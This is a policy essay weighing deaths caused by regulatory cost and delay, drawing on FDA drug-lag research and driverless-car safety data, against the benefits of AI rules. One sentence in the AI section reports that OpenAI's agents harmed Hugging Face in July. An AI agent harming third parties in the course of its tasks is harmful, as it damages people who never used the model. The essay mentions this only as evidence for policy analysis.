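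A rule can pass the test and still be poor value. At $40 million per life, the arsenic limit would cost over four times what American agencies are usually willing to pay to save one. The cost of removing arsenic could also endanger people more directly. The head of the EPA said it had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even worse water. An official could check that claim by testing the wells, but nobody could identify the people who died because their water bills went up.

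### Broughel's AI rule

James Broughel applied the method to AI in an article for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He was responding to a draft White House memo that would have required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and assess the effects of their AI systems. His example is an imaginary rule that costs $1 billion immediately and saves 50 lives five years later. At a threshold of one death per $75 million, the cost would cause about 13 deaths, so the rule would make people less safe for five years and safer after that.

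Broughel then adds economic growth. He assumes that people would have invested $750 million of the $1 billion and spent the rest. The investment would have grown by 7% a year, while the threshold rises by 2% a year as people get richer. He writes that after about ten years the induced deaths cancel out the 50 lives saved, and that from then on the rule makes people less safe.

He does not show the arithmetic for the ten years, and his assumptions give a much later date. In millions of dollars, the number of induced deaths after *t* years is

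250 / 75 + (750 × 1.07<sup>*t*</sup>) / (75 × 1.02<sup>*t*</sup>) ≈ 3.3 + 10 × 1.049<sup>*t*</sup>

This comes to 13 deaths at the start, between 19 and 20 after ten years, and 29 after twenty. It reaches 50 after about 32 years. Getting there in ten years would require the lost investment to grow by about 19% a year, or the threshold to be about $29 million. Ten years would also be about right if the rule saved only 20 people. Broughel has elsewhere called a return of 5 to 6% reasonable, though he thinks a higher one may suit government projects. At 5 to 6%, the reversal takes 40 to 53 years.

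The example also treats the $750 million in two incompatible ways. Money that people would have invested would not have bought health care that year, so losing it can't cause ten deaths straight away. It can cause deaths only later, when they would have spent the returns. So the initial toll should be closer to three than 13. This makes the rule look better in its early years, and the long-run result depends on how investments perform over several decades.

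### Does losing income kill people?

In 1992 the White House budget office held up a proposed rule on air contaminants at construction and maritime workplaces because its cost might cause more deaths than the rule prevented. Congress summoned two of the office's analysts to testify. The General Accounting Office, which investigates spending for Congress, criticised the calculation, saying nobody had shown that low income causes early death.

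Illness also makes people poor, because sick people work less and spend their savings. Education may make people both richer and healthier. Kerry Smith and colleagues reanalysed the international data that *Health-Health Analysis* (Lutter and Morrall, 1994) had used to estimate a threshold of $9 to $12 million. When they controlled for more differences between countries, the estimated effect of income on health fell to a tenth of its original size and was no longer statistically significant.

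Better evidence comes from people whose incomes changed for reasons unrelated to their health. Broughel and Viscusi review many studies of such people, and the results conflict. Evans and Topoleski found that deaths in a county fell by 2% four or more years after a Native American casino opened there. Lindahl found that winners among Swedish lottery players were less likely to die, but a later study by Cesarini and colleagues found no effect on adult deaths. A change in the law gave some American pensioners larger payments than slightly younger ones, and those with the larger payments died at a higher rate.

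Broughel and Viscusi reply that many of the studies that found no effect cover only a few years, or only adults, while money probably matters most in childhood. They conclude that the effect is hard to measure but not zero. That is reasonable, since almost everyone spends some of their income on staying alive. But the effect could still be very small. If it were a tenth of what they assume, the $1 billion rule would cause about one death instead of 13.

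They prefer the indirect method because illness can't distort it. The method avoids this distortion by assuming that an extra $9.4 million of health spending prevents a death. The threshold would be higher if it accounted for health spending that buys comfort or does nothing useful, and lower if it accounted for the safety people buy through better housing and food.

### Where the money goes

An audit fee becomes income that the auditor can spend on health care. Society still loses the other useful work the auditor could have done. But some of the sums that companies count as costs are only transfers. If Illinois fines a developer $1 million, the state has the money and can spend it on clinics. Broughel rightly distinguishes between what a company spends and what society gives up, though he uses the distinction mainly to argue that costs are larger than they look.

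The number of deaths also depends on who becomes poorer. Keeney (1997), in *Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations*, calculated one death per $5 million if everybody pays the same amount, and one per $11.5 million if people pay in proportion to their incomes. By these estimates, a $1 billion cost would cause 200 deaths in the first case and about 87 in the second. Graham worried in 1992 that many regulatory costs fall mostly on the poor. Frontier AI rules may be different while shareholders, who are richer than average, absorb the cost, but customers will pay instead if developers raise their prices.

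Portney and Stavins (1994), in *Regulatory Review of Environmental Policy*, argued that a rule is likely to damage health only when it causes large losses of income, for example by putting people out of work. A billion dollars is about $3 per American, and losing $3 would not obviously kill anyone. The reply is that a tiny increase in risk adds up across a large population. Thirteen deaths among 340 million people is a risk of 1 in 26 million per person, far too small for any study to detect.

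Supporters of the arsenic limit can't easily dismiss this calculation, because they too multiply a tiny risk per person by millions of people. To be consistent, they must accept both calculations or explain why one is better supported. In Keeney's model, spreading a cost thinly made little difference to the number of deaths, but nobody has observed deaths from losses of a few dollars. The claim that a rule's cost leads to deaths is much stronger when the rule closes a factory.

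A full cost-benefit analysis should also not count the same loss twice. If a rule costs people $1 billion, that figure already includes the health care they would have bought with some of the money. Broughel and Viscusi suggest adding the induced deaths to the analysis, but counting both the deaths and the full $1 billion would overstate the harm. The deaths make most sense in a separate test that counts only lives.

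### Rules against rare catastrophes

The test needs a figure for the lives a rule saves. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) reports that the EPA recently proposed weaker controls on plants that sterilise products with ethylene oxide, which causes cancer. The agency estimated how much money the industry would save but declined to estimate the harm to health. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether the change would save lives on balance. Analysts of AI rules also lack a figure for lives saved, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

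But the analyst can work backwards, as with the German reactors, to how effective the rule would have to be. If a catastrophe would kill *D* people, the rule breaks even when it reduces the chance of one by

*K* / (*W* × *D*)

For a $1 billion rule and a $75 million threshold, the rule has to save 13 lives on average. If the catastrophe it targets would kill 50 people, the rule must reduce the chance of it by 27 percentage points, which is a large reduction. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a reduction of 1 in 75,000 is enough, and if it would kill the whole human population, about 1 in 600 million is enough. Using Keeney's lowest threshold instead would make the required reductions about nine times larger, but the one for the whole population would still be tiny.

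This doesn't prove that the rule is worthwhile. Broughel and Viscusi point out that calculating how many terrorist attacks a rule must prevent doesn't show that it prevents any. A supporter still has to explain how the rule would stop a catastrophe. But a critic who treats the benefit as zero because nobody can measure it has made the same omission as the EPA.

Many AI rules, such as those that protect privacy or prevent discrimination, are not meant to save lives. Broughel says these rules have mortality costs too, which may be true. But a test that counted only lives saved would reject all of them, along with public libraries and most of what people buy.

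Light measures would probably induce too few deaths to matter. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year for audits, the $50 million total would induce less than one death a year at a threshold of $75 million per death, and about six at Keeney's lowest threshold. A slowdown that cost the economy $100 billion a year would induce about 1,300 deaths a year at the $75 million threshold, which is a serious objection if the slowdown does little to reduce the danger. That figure counts only deaths from lower incomes, and a slowdown could also cause deaths by delaying medicines.

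## Counting deaths from delay: the evidence from drug approval

Deaths from a delayed medicine are easier to estimate than deaths from lower incomes, because researchers know which disease the medicine treats and often how many people it saves each year. Americans have argued about such deaths for over fifty years, mostly because of a law Congress passed in 1962. Critics of AI rules have borrowed both the argument and the phrase "invisible graveyard" from that dispute.

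### What the 1962 law did

Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and could do so only if the company had not shown that the drug was safe. That year, the Kefauver-Harris amendments added a requirement for proof that the drug works, removed the time limit, and gave the agency control over trials in people.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to find out whether patients had gained from the 1962 drug law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, so he built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market and fitted it to the years before the law. It predicted about 41 a year for the rest of the 1960s, and he attributed the whole difference between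 the predicted and actual numbers to the law.

Having fewer new drugs would benefit patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been selling many useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have tried them and then stopped prescribing them. But the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 held the same market share four years after launch as after one. He estimated that patients were losing $300 to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the law saved them only $100 to $150 million on ineffective drugs, and he thought the realistic figure was less than half that. The net effect was like a 5 to 10% tax on Americans' prescription spending.

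Peltzman's paper is a standard source for the claim that the FDA causes deaths, but it contains no count of deaths. He measured benefits by what people were willing to pay, left safety to a longer study, and warned readers to treat his figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

His method also has weaknesses. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) were among the first economists to respond, in a comment in the same journal, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Gieringer (1985), himself a critic of the FDA, collects the main objections in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*. The slowdown began some months before the law took effect, it also occurred in other countries, and companies may have become more careful on their own after the thalidomide disaster. Sales are also a poor measure of a drug's health benefits, since worthless patent medicines had once sold extremely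 well.

Peltzman had partial answers. His model accounts for nearly all of the fall before the law, from 63 new compounds in 1959 to 27 just before it passed. He also cited data showing that American companies introduced 13% more new drugs than British ones in 1960–61 but 48% fewer in 1966–71. Gieringer cites a later study by Steven Wiggins that used only data from the 1970s and found that regulation reduced new drug introductions by 60%. The law probably caused much of the decline, though not necessarily all of it.

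The law may have improved drug quality. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, Peltzman found that 16 of the 80 new drugs from 1960–62 were of doubtful value or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70, about half the share. He noted that the difference might be due to chance (the odds were about 7%) and that the waste was small in both periods. Critics can also cite a 1983 survey by Grabowski and Vernon, quoted in *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, that found little general support for the idea that the missing drugs were mostly marginal or ineffective.

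### The drug lag

The evidence on deaths from delay came from comparing countries. The pharmacologist William Wardell noticed that useful drugs often reached Britain years before the United States, a gap that became known as the drug lag. Nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill, reached American patients in 1971, five years after it reached British patients. According to Econlib, Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because they took more dangerous pills in the meantime. A government study cited by Gieringer found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States.

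Gieringer reasoned that if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, delaying it for a year leads to 1,000 deaths. He used death statistics and conversations with doctors to estimate how much new drugs had reduced American death rates. For 1960 to 1977, he estimated 33 to 68 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people, mostly from strokes and high blood pressure. In a country of 220 million, that is roughly 73,000 to 150,000 lives saved a year by 1977. If all those drugs had arrived a year late, the delay would have caused about that many deaths in total, or 4,000 to 9,000 for each of the 17 years. Gieringer calls these figures a "best guess", but they explain why small delays worry the critics so much.

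The calculation must also include the harms the FDA prevents. Gieringer proposed measuring these by comparing deaths and injuries from new drugs in the United States with those in countries that had laxer rules. This is a sensible test, although it leaves out any harm the FDA prevented that did not first happen in another country.

### Working through beta-blockers

Both halves fit in one formula. Let *b* be the lives a drug would save each year if it works, *y* the years of delay, *q* the chance that it works, and *m* the number of people it would kill, if it turned out to be harmful, before anyone withdrew it. If the delay is long enough to expose a harmful drug, the expected number of deaths that the delay causes is

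*q* × *b* × *y* − (1 − *q*) × *m*

Beta-blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease, are the critics' favourite example. The FDA stopped approving new ones in the 1970s because some had caused cancer in animals. According to *How many people has the FDA killed today?* (2014), a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, Louis Lasagna, a pharmacologist at Tufts University, estimated that 119,000 people who might have been helped died during an eight-year delay. That is nearly 15,000 a year. An opinion column in The Patriot Post (2011) reports that when the FDA approved a beta-blocker in 1981 for preventing second heart attacks, it said the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. The column estimates that the wait caused up to 100,000 deaths. Neither source is strong, but their estimates are fairly close.

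Both totals assume that *q* is 1. Beta-blockers turned out to work, but officials in the 1970s had to decide without knowing that. A later mistake with the same drugs gives some idea of *m*. Hawkes (2013), in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*, reports an Imperial College London analysis of a guideline that told doctors to give beta-blockers to patients having other kinds of surgery. The guideline relied heavily on a trial by a researcher whose work was later discredited, and following it may have killed up to 10,000 people in Britain. The United States has about five times as many people, so a similar mistake there might kill up to 50,000.

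| Chance that the drug works | Net deaths from the delay if a harmful drug would kill 10,000 | Net deaths from the delay if a harmful drug would kill 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 119,000 | 119,000 |
| 50% | 54,500 | 34,500 |
| 30% | 28,700 | 700 |
| 10% | 2,900 | −33,100 |

The delay saves lives in the last cell. With the larger figure for harm, it saves lives whenever the drug has less than about a 30% chance of working. Even so, an eight-year delay for a drug this useful is hard to defend unless officials had good reason to be pessimistic.

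The critics' totals are probably too high for other reasons too. Results from a large Norwegian trial showing that the beta-blocker timolol prevents deaths after a heart attack came out only in 1981, so for much of the eight years researchers were still learning how much these drugs helped. The FDA had also approved another beta-blocker, propranolol, in 1968. American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, and Tabarrok stresses in *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* that this is common in hospitals. Some of the patients counted as dying from the delay could therefore have taken propranolol.

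Choosing drugs that turned out well also biases the count of deaths from delay. Wardell estimated that practolol, a beta-blocker on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But British doctors largely abandoned it in the mid-1970s because it had damaged some patients' eyes. A fair count would apply the same method to every drug that the FDA held up, including those whose delay nobody now regrets.

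### Why officials might still be too slow

The critics attribute the delays to the asymmetry in Tommy's story, where the victims of a bad drug can be identified but the victims of a late one cannot. Wardell added that approval abruptly takes a drug from trials on a few hundred or a few thousand patients to several million users in its first year, often with much less supervision. An official who is unsure how doctors will use the drug has an understandable reason to wait.

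The incentive to delay can change, however. Complaints about the drug lag led to congressional hearings in 1979, after which the FDA created a faster route for important drugs. Gieringer reports that approval times for these fell by as much as 40%, to an average of 19 months. One of them was Oraflex, an arthritis drug that its maker withdrew in 1982 after it had harmed 61 patients in Britain and 11 in the United States. Critics demanded stricter rules, though some patients said that nothing else had helped them as much. The FDA can therefore face pressure from either side, depending on recent events. The incentive to delay is a reason to check the FDA's decisions, but it is not evidence of how large its errors are.

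### Too strict for some diseases and too lax for others

The most careful attempt to measure these errors compares the FDA's usual standard of proof with one that minimises expected harm. A company normally has to run a trial in which a drug that does nothing would have only a 2.5% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, a working paper, argue that this figure is arbitrary, because it came into medicine from manufacturing and other industries and is the same for every disease. Their alternative works as follows:

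1. Measure how bad the disease is on a scale from 0 to 1. They add the number of deaths to the years that people live with disability, weighted by severity, and divide by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
2. Measure the harm from medical treatment in the same way. The result, 0.07, is the cost per patient of approving a useless drug, which they assume has side effects.
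3. Add the costs of the trial itself. Some volunteers take a drug that may be useless, and every extra volunteer delays a good drug for everyone else.
4. Assume a 50% chance that the drug works.
5. Find the size of trial and the standard of proof that make the expected total harm as small as possible.

For pancreatic cancer, failing to approve a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so the best approval standard is much looser. For prostate cancer, approving a useless drug is the worse mistake.

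| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat studied 25 diseases and found the usual 2.5% significance threshold too strict for 20 and too lax for five, among them diabetes and breast cancer. The published version of their paper, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), puts the optimal threshold at 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Tabarrok welcomed the working paper in FEE as support for his view that the FDA is far too conservative. The results do support him for the deadliest diseases,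 but they favor a stricter threshold for some diseases that affect millions of Americans.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption in step 4. Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer and half of them work. A conventional trial, with a 90% chance of recognising a good drug, would approve 45 good drugs and one useless drug. The looser standard would approve 49 good drugs and 14 useless ones. If missing a good drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one, the looser standard does less than half as much harm. But if only 10 of the 100 drugs work, the conventional trial would approve nine good drugs and two useless ones, while the looser standard would approve all ten good drugs and 25 useless ones, doing about twice as much harm. Leaving aside the costs of running the trial, the two standards do equal harm when about 22% of the drugs work.

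Montazerhodjat and Lo found the same sensitivity in the other direction. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best standard would let a useless drug pass 51.2% of the time, partly because the best trial would be smaller. They think the FDA should set this probability using what it already knows about similar drugs. That idea is closer to practice than it was in 2015, because the FDA now has draft guidance on such methods. The guidance, discussed in *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), treats the starting probability as information from before the study, not as a personal belief.

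Their model leaves out what happens after approval. A bad drug can be withdrawn, which would justify a looser standard, but people also stop collecting some evidence once a drug is on sale, which would justify a stricter one.

### What faster approval costs

Defenders of the FDA usually start with thalidomide. A German company introduced it as a sedative in 1957, and it was on sale in over 40 countries before doctors connected it with severe birth defects, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*. Thousands of children were born with missing or deformed limbs. The FDA had not approved it, so relatively few American families suffered. In the formula, *b* was small because the sedative had many substitutes, and *m* turned out to be enormous, so delay was clearly right.

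But the thalidomide case supports the old law, because the FDA kept the drug off the market with the powers it already had. Wardell and Lasagna argue in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the requirements Congress added in 1962 in response would not have prevented such a tragedy. The case is therefore good evidence for checking safety, but not for requiring proof of effectiveness.

Dangerous drugs have also passed the FDA's review. A study summarised by PNHP, an American doctors' group, counted 17 FDA-approved drugs that left the market as unsafe over an 18-year period. Doctors prescribed them at 112 million office visits. The researchers want the FDA to reconsider policies that encourage rapid approval. Their count shows how widely doctors can prescribe an unsafe drug, but not that slower reviews would have caught these drugs. Testing that would require comparing drugs that had fast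 reviews with similar drugs that had slow ones.

Accelerated approval can cause a different kind of harm. Since 1992 the FDA has allowed companies to sell some drugs for serious conditions based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if they confirm the real benefit later. The confirmation can take years or fail. The FDA approved Makena this way in 2011 to prevent premature births. A larger trial published in 2019 found that it did not work. The FDA withdrew its approval in 2023, after pregnant women had taken injections for 12 years that probably did not help them.

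Critics answer that patients can judge for themselves. Gieringer would let companies sell any drug as long as they warn buyers about what nobody has tested. But somebody has to produce the information, and Peltzman explained in a footnote why a market may not produce enough of it. If an independent laboratory sells its evaluations to patients, people who have not paid will soon hear the results, and if it sells them to drug companies, patients have reason to doubt them.

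Wardell and Lasagna describe a private system that worked for a while. From 1905 the American Medical Association examined drugs, and its journals eventually accepted advertisements only for products that met its standards, which drove many quacks out of business. In 1955 the association stopped giving its seal of acceptance to approved products. The likely reasons included the growing workload, the cost, and a loss of militancy among its staff. Senator Kefauver suspected that it also wanted to sell more advertising. Private testing is possible, but nobody had to keep paying for it. The British surgery guideline shows what can happen when doctors, who know far more than patients, rely on a trial they should not have trusted.

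### Learning and waiting

Drug delays include the time a trial takes to show whether a drug works and the time an application sits on an official's desk. The second kind harms patients without any benefit, because nobody learns anything from it. Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that around 1980 the average time from application to approval was 34 months, although the law allowed six. Some of that time was useful, because reviewers found gaps and companies filled them, but it is hard to believe that all of it was.

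In the formula, waiting and learning both add to *y*, but only learning can reduce the chance of approving a harmful drug, so it can be worth the increase.

The Covid-19 vaccines clearly show the difference between time spent learning whether a drug works and time spent waiting for approval, because the dates are known. Pfizer and BioNTech started their main trial, with more than 40,000 volunteers, on 27 July 2020 and announced on 9 November that the vaccine worked. Almost all of those 105 days were spent learning. The companies applied to the FDA on 20 November, and the agency authorised the vaccine 21 days later, on 11 December. Britain had authorised it on 2 December. Over 2,000 Americans died of Covid each day during those three weeks. If the vaccine could have stopped every death at once, the wait would have cost more than 40,000 lives, but doses were scarce and took weeks to work, so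 the real number was much lower. Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA* reports the blogger's view that delays to Covid tests and vaccines together caused thousands of unnecessary deaths, which seems plausible.

During these 21 days, FDA staff analysed the trial data themselves and discussed the data in public, which may have made people more willing to have the vaccine. Critics should therefore object only to the days not needed for the analysis.

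Changing the order of the work saved more time. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they would normally run one after another, and the American government paid to manufacture several vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. This risked money instead of lives, and it cut months from the process without making the main trials smaller.

A longer trial would still not have found every side effect. In April 2021 American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a rare kind of blood clot among nearly 7 million people. At about one case per million, a trial that vaccinated 22,000 people had only about a 2% chance of including even one. Officials could learn of the risk only by letting people use the vaccine and watching closely for side effects, as Wildavsky would have expected. They were then able to act on what they learned, resuming vaccinations with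 a warning ten days after the pause.

### What carries over to AI

The distinction between learning and waiting carries over to AI almost unchanged. If a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act gave a regulator six months to review a model and the safety tests took three weeks, critics could reasonably object to the remaining five months or more, but not to the tests. The remedy is also similar, because evaluators could start testing early versions of a model before training ends. A developer that refuses them access until the last moment causes part of the delay itself.

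The problem of paying for information also arises with AI. Customers can't easily judge whether a model is dangerous, and they have little reason to pay for tests that benefit everyone. Illinois partly solves this by making developers pay for audits. But the developers also choose the auditors, so Peltzman's doubt about evaluations bought by the seller applies to these audits.

The death counts apply much less well to AI. A drug treats a particular condition, and a trial can show how many people it helps. A general AI model has thousands of uses, many of which save no lives. If AI helps to discover a medicine, that medicine would still need its own trials to establish its benefit. Patients waiting for a drug like nitrazepam had only worse alternatives, whereas people waiting for a new model can usually keep using last year's.

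The harms from drugs and AI models differ even more. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, usually at a rate that doctors can estimate, and its maker can withdraw it. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, the harm from approving a useless drug is the number of patients multiplied by the average harm to each, so the total has a limit. An AI model can harm people who never used it, as OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face in July, and the damage need not be proportional to the number of customers. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often the most serious harms will occur. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

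A critic who applies the drug calculation to AI can therefore estimate *y* from the text of a rule, and perhaps *b* for a narrow use such as reading X-rays. For the most capable models, *m* matters most, and the FDA's history is least useful for estimating it. The comparison is strongest for AI products that resemble drugs, with a defined purpose, a limited group of users and a maker that can withdraw them. For these products, a long wait for approval would probably cause deaths, much as Wardell described.

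## Estimating which benefits of AI a rule would delay

For an AI product that resembles a drug, a critic can multiply the lives it would save each year by the number of years a rule would delay it. Advocates of lighter regulation usually estimate the lives saved, or offer a story in place of an estimate, but they rarely estimate the length of the delay. They also tend to assume that the rule is the only thing keeping the benefit from people.

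### How advocates make the claim

In a Cato Institute paper, *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), Joshua Levine argues that the cost of a rule includes every project, product and discovery it prevents. He sorts state laws into those that study AI, those that assign liability for AI-generated content, and those that regulate AI models, and thinks the last group is the greatest threat because it affects the most uses. He cites forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10% within a few years, but does not estimate how much of that gain any law would delay, or for how long.

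Some of his evidence is also weak. He says Colorado's 2024 law prohibits innovations that nobody has shown to be safe, but as passed it mainly required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, which is a much weaker demand. He also blames regulation for Europe's weakness in technology, noting that the seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU. That gap is too large and too old for one kind of law to explain.

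In a Newsday essay, Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, imagines a St. Louis startup in 2028 whose model spots pancreatic cancer six months earlier than the best radiologists. A 2025 state law requires a yearly bias audit by outside experts, but there are too few of them. The startup loses its funding, its founders move to Singapore, and thousands of Americans miss an innovation that would have saved their lives. Frazier says the story is fictional "so far". In The Fulcrum's *The Future We'll Miss*, he lists four real technologies that are reaching people too slowly. He blames red tape for the slow spread of AI in medicine, including breast cancer detection. He says the other three are slow because cell researchers lack computing power, weather forecasters lack good data, and local governments aren't ready to train firefighters in virtual reality. Repealing AI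 rules would not speed up any of those three.

*New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk* (Prainsack and Forgó, 2024) criticises the EU's AI Act for sorting systems by risk while ignoring what the public would gain from them. A medical device that uses AI has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements on top of ordinary device certification, while a smartwatch sold as a lifestyle gadget avoids both, even if it is equally risky. Prainsack and Forgó think such rules could hold back applications whose benefits outweigh their risks. Their objection is harder to dismiss because they favour strong regulation. They deny that regulation as such stifles innovation, since clear rules also give companies certainty, and they attribute Europe's lag partly to its fragmented digital market and low public investment.

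### Attributing the delay

Anyone who wants to test a claim like Frazier's can take four steps:

1. Name the benefit, and say what people would use without it.
2. Check whether the rule covers the systems that produce it.
3. Find out what else is holding it up.
4. Count only the delay that the rule adds.

Let *b* be the yearly benefit of the new system and *e* the yearly benefit of what people already have. Suppose the rule would hold the system back for *r* years, and the other obstacles would hold it back for *s* years during the same period. The benefit lost to the rule is

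(*b* − *e*) × max(0, *r* − *s*)

If the work that the rule requires can start only after the other obstacles are gone, all of *r* counts.

Suppose Frazier's startup needs three years of clinical studies before hospitals will trust its model, and a year to get an audit. If it can do both at once, the audit adds no delay. If the law makes it wait for the study results before applying, the audit adds a year. If a shortage of auditors stretches the audit to four years, it adds a year even when it overlaps with the studies. So the law's timetable and the supply of auditors affect the delay more than whether the law requires an audit. Frazier's remedies fit this fairly well, since he wants expiry dates, scheduled reviews of whether a law works, and money for the agencies that enforce it.

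The formula can understate the loss. A one-year delay only postpones a large company's launch, but it may bankrupt a startup, and patients then have to wait until someone else has the same idea. The formula can also overstate the loss, because *b* is usually an advocate's forecast, and many promising systems turn out not to work.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best evidence of any life-saving use of AI. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It estimates that they had 841 fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

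Waymo calculated these figures itself, but outside evidence is consistent with them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's own researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), found the largest gain at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (confidence interval 87 to 99%).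 The cars did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to comparing cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that tested part of this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, so the age of the other cars explains little of the difference.

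The comparison in Waymo's safety data also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The data covers too few miles to compare deaths separately, since human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 270 million miles at the national rate.

*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, down from 39,254 in 2024. If driverless cars did all the driving and prevented 80% of these deaths, they would save about 29,000 people a year. Multiplying this number by the years that a state keeps the cars out would overstate the deaths caused by the delay if the cars would have done only part of the driving in those years.

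But the size of the fleet currently limits that benefit more than the law does. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and, by its own account, drives over 4 million miles a week, or about 1,000 per car. Its yearly total is a little over 200 million miles, while Americans drive about 3.3 trillion. Waymo would need about 640,000 cars to do 1% of the country's driving, which would save roughly 300 lives a year if the cars prevented 80% of deaths. Human driving is also becoming safer, which slowly shrinks the benefit. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects that traffic deaths fell in the first quarter of 2026, for the 16th quarter in a row.

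Some laws do keep driverless cars out. About half the country permits them, but New York and Washington, D.C., still require a person behind the wheel, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026). Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) reports that New York's governor withdrew a proposal in February 2026 to allow commercial services outside New York City. If the withdrawal kept 1,000 Waymo cars off the state's roads for a year, then at the crash rates Waymo recorded up to December 2025, those cars would have prevented about 166 injury crashes, about ten of them serious or fatal. They would probably have prevented less than one death.

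Even this estimate may be too high for the country as a whole. If Waymo can get only a limited number of cars, it will send the 1,000 to Houston or Dallas, and they will prevent crashes there instead of in New York. The rule leads to more deaths nationally only if Waymo would have built more cars to serve New York, which becomes more likely as manufacturing gets easier.

New York did not pull its robotaxi plan out of precaution about AI either. Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* reports that a union representing over 20,000 taxi and rideshare drivers opposed the plan because the cars could take their jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reports that labour groups blocked bills that would have helped the industry in at least eight states that year. A critic can fairly object to protecting jobs when that reduces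 safety, but these cases are weak evidence about precautionary rules. A New Jersey bill is closer to a precautionary rule. It would require cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor (Axios, *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*, 2026), which would shut out any company that relies on cameras alone.

The best-known estimate of deaths from delaying driverless cars is in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the think tank RAND. They modelled 500 possible futures and described two in detail. In one, people can buy driverless cars in 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of the country's driving by 2060. In the other, regulators insist on near perfection, so the cars arrive in 2040 and do 80% of the driving 30 years later. By 2070 the early start has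 saved 1.1 million lives and the late one 580,000. The early start did better over the long term in all 500 futures.

The model was a useful answer to people who wanted perfection, but it attributes the whole 20-year delay to regulators. No such car went on sale in 2020, even in states that would have allowed it, because the technology wasn't ready. In 2026 Waymo was still selling rides instead of cars. A critic who blames caution for the full difference of 520,000 lives is including years when regulators had nothing to block.

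Kalra thought the right time to introduce the cars was somewhere between the two scenarios, and she also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. Cruise, Waymo's main rival, faced a similar backlash. California suspended its permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Waymo kept operating, so the backlash did not stop the whole industry.

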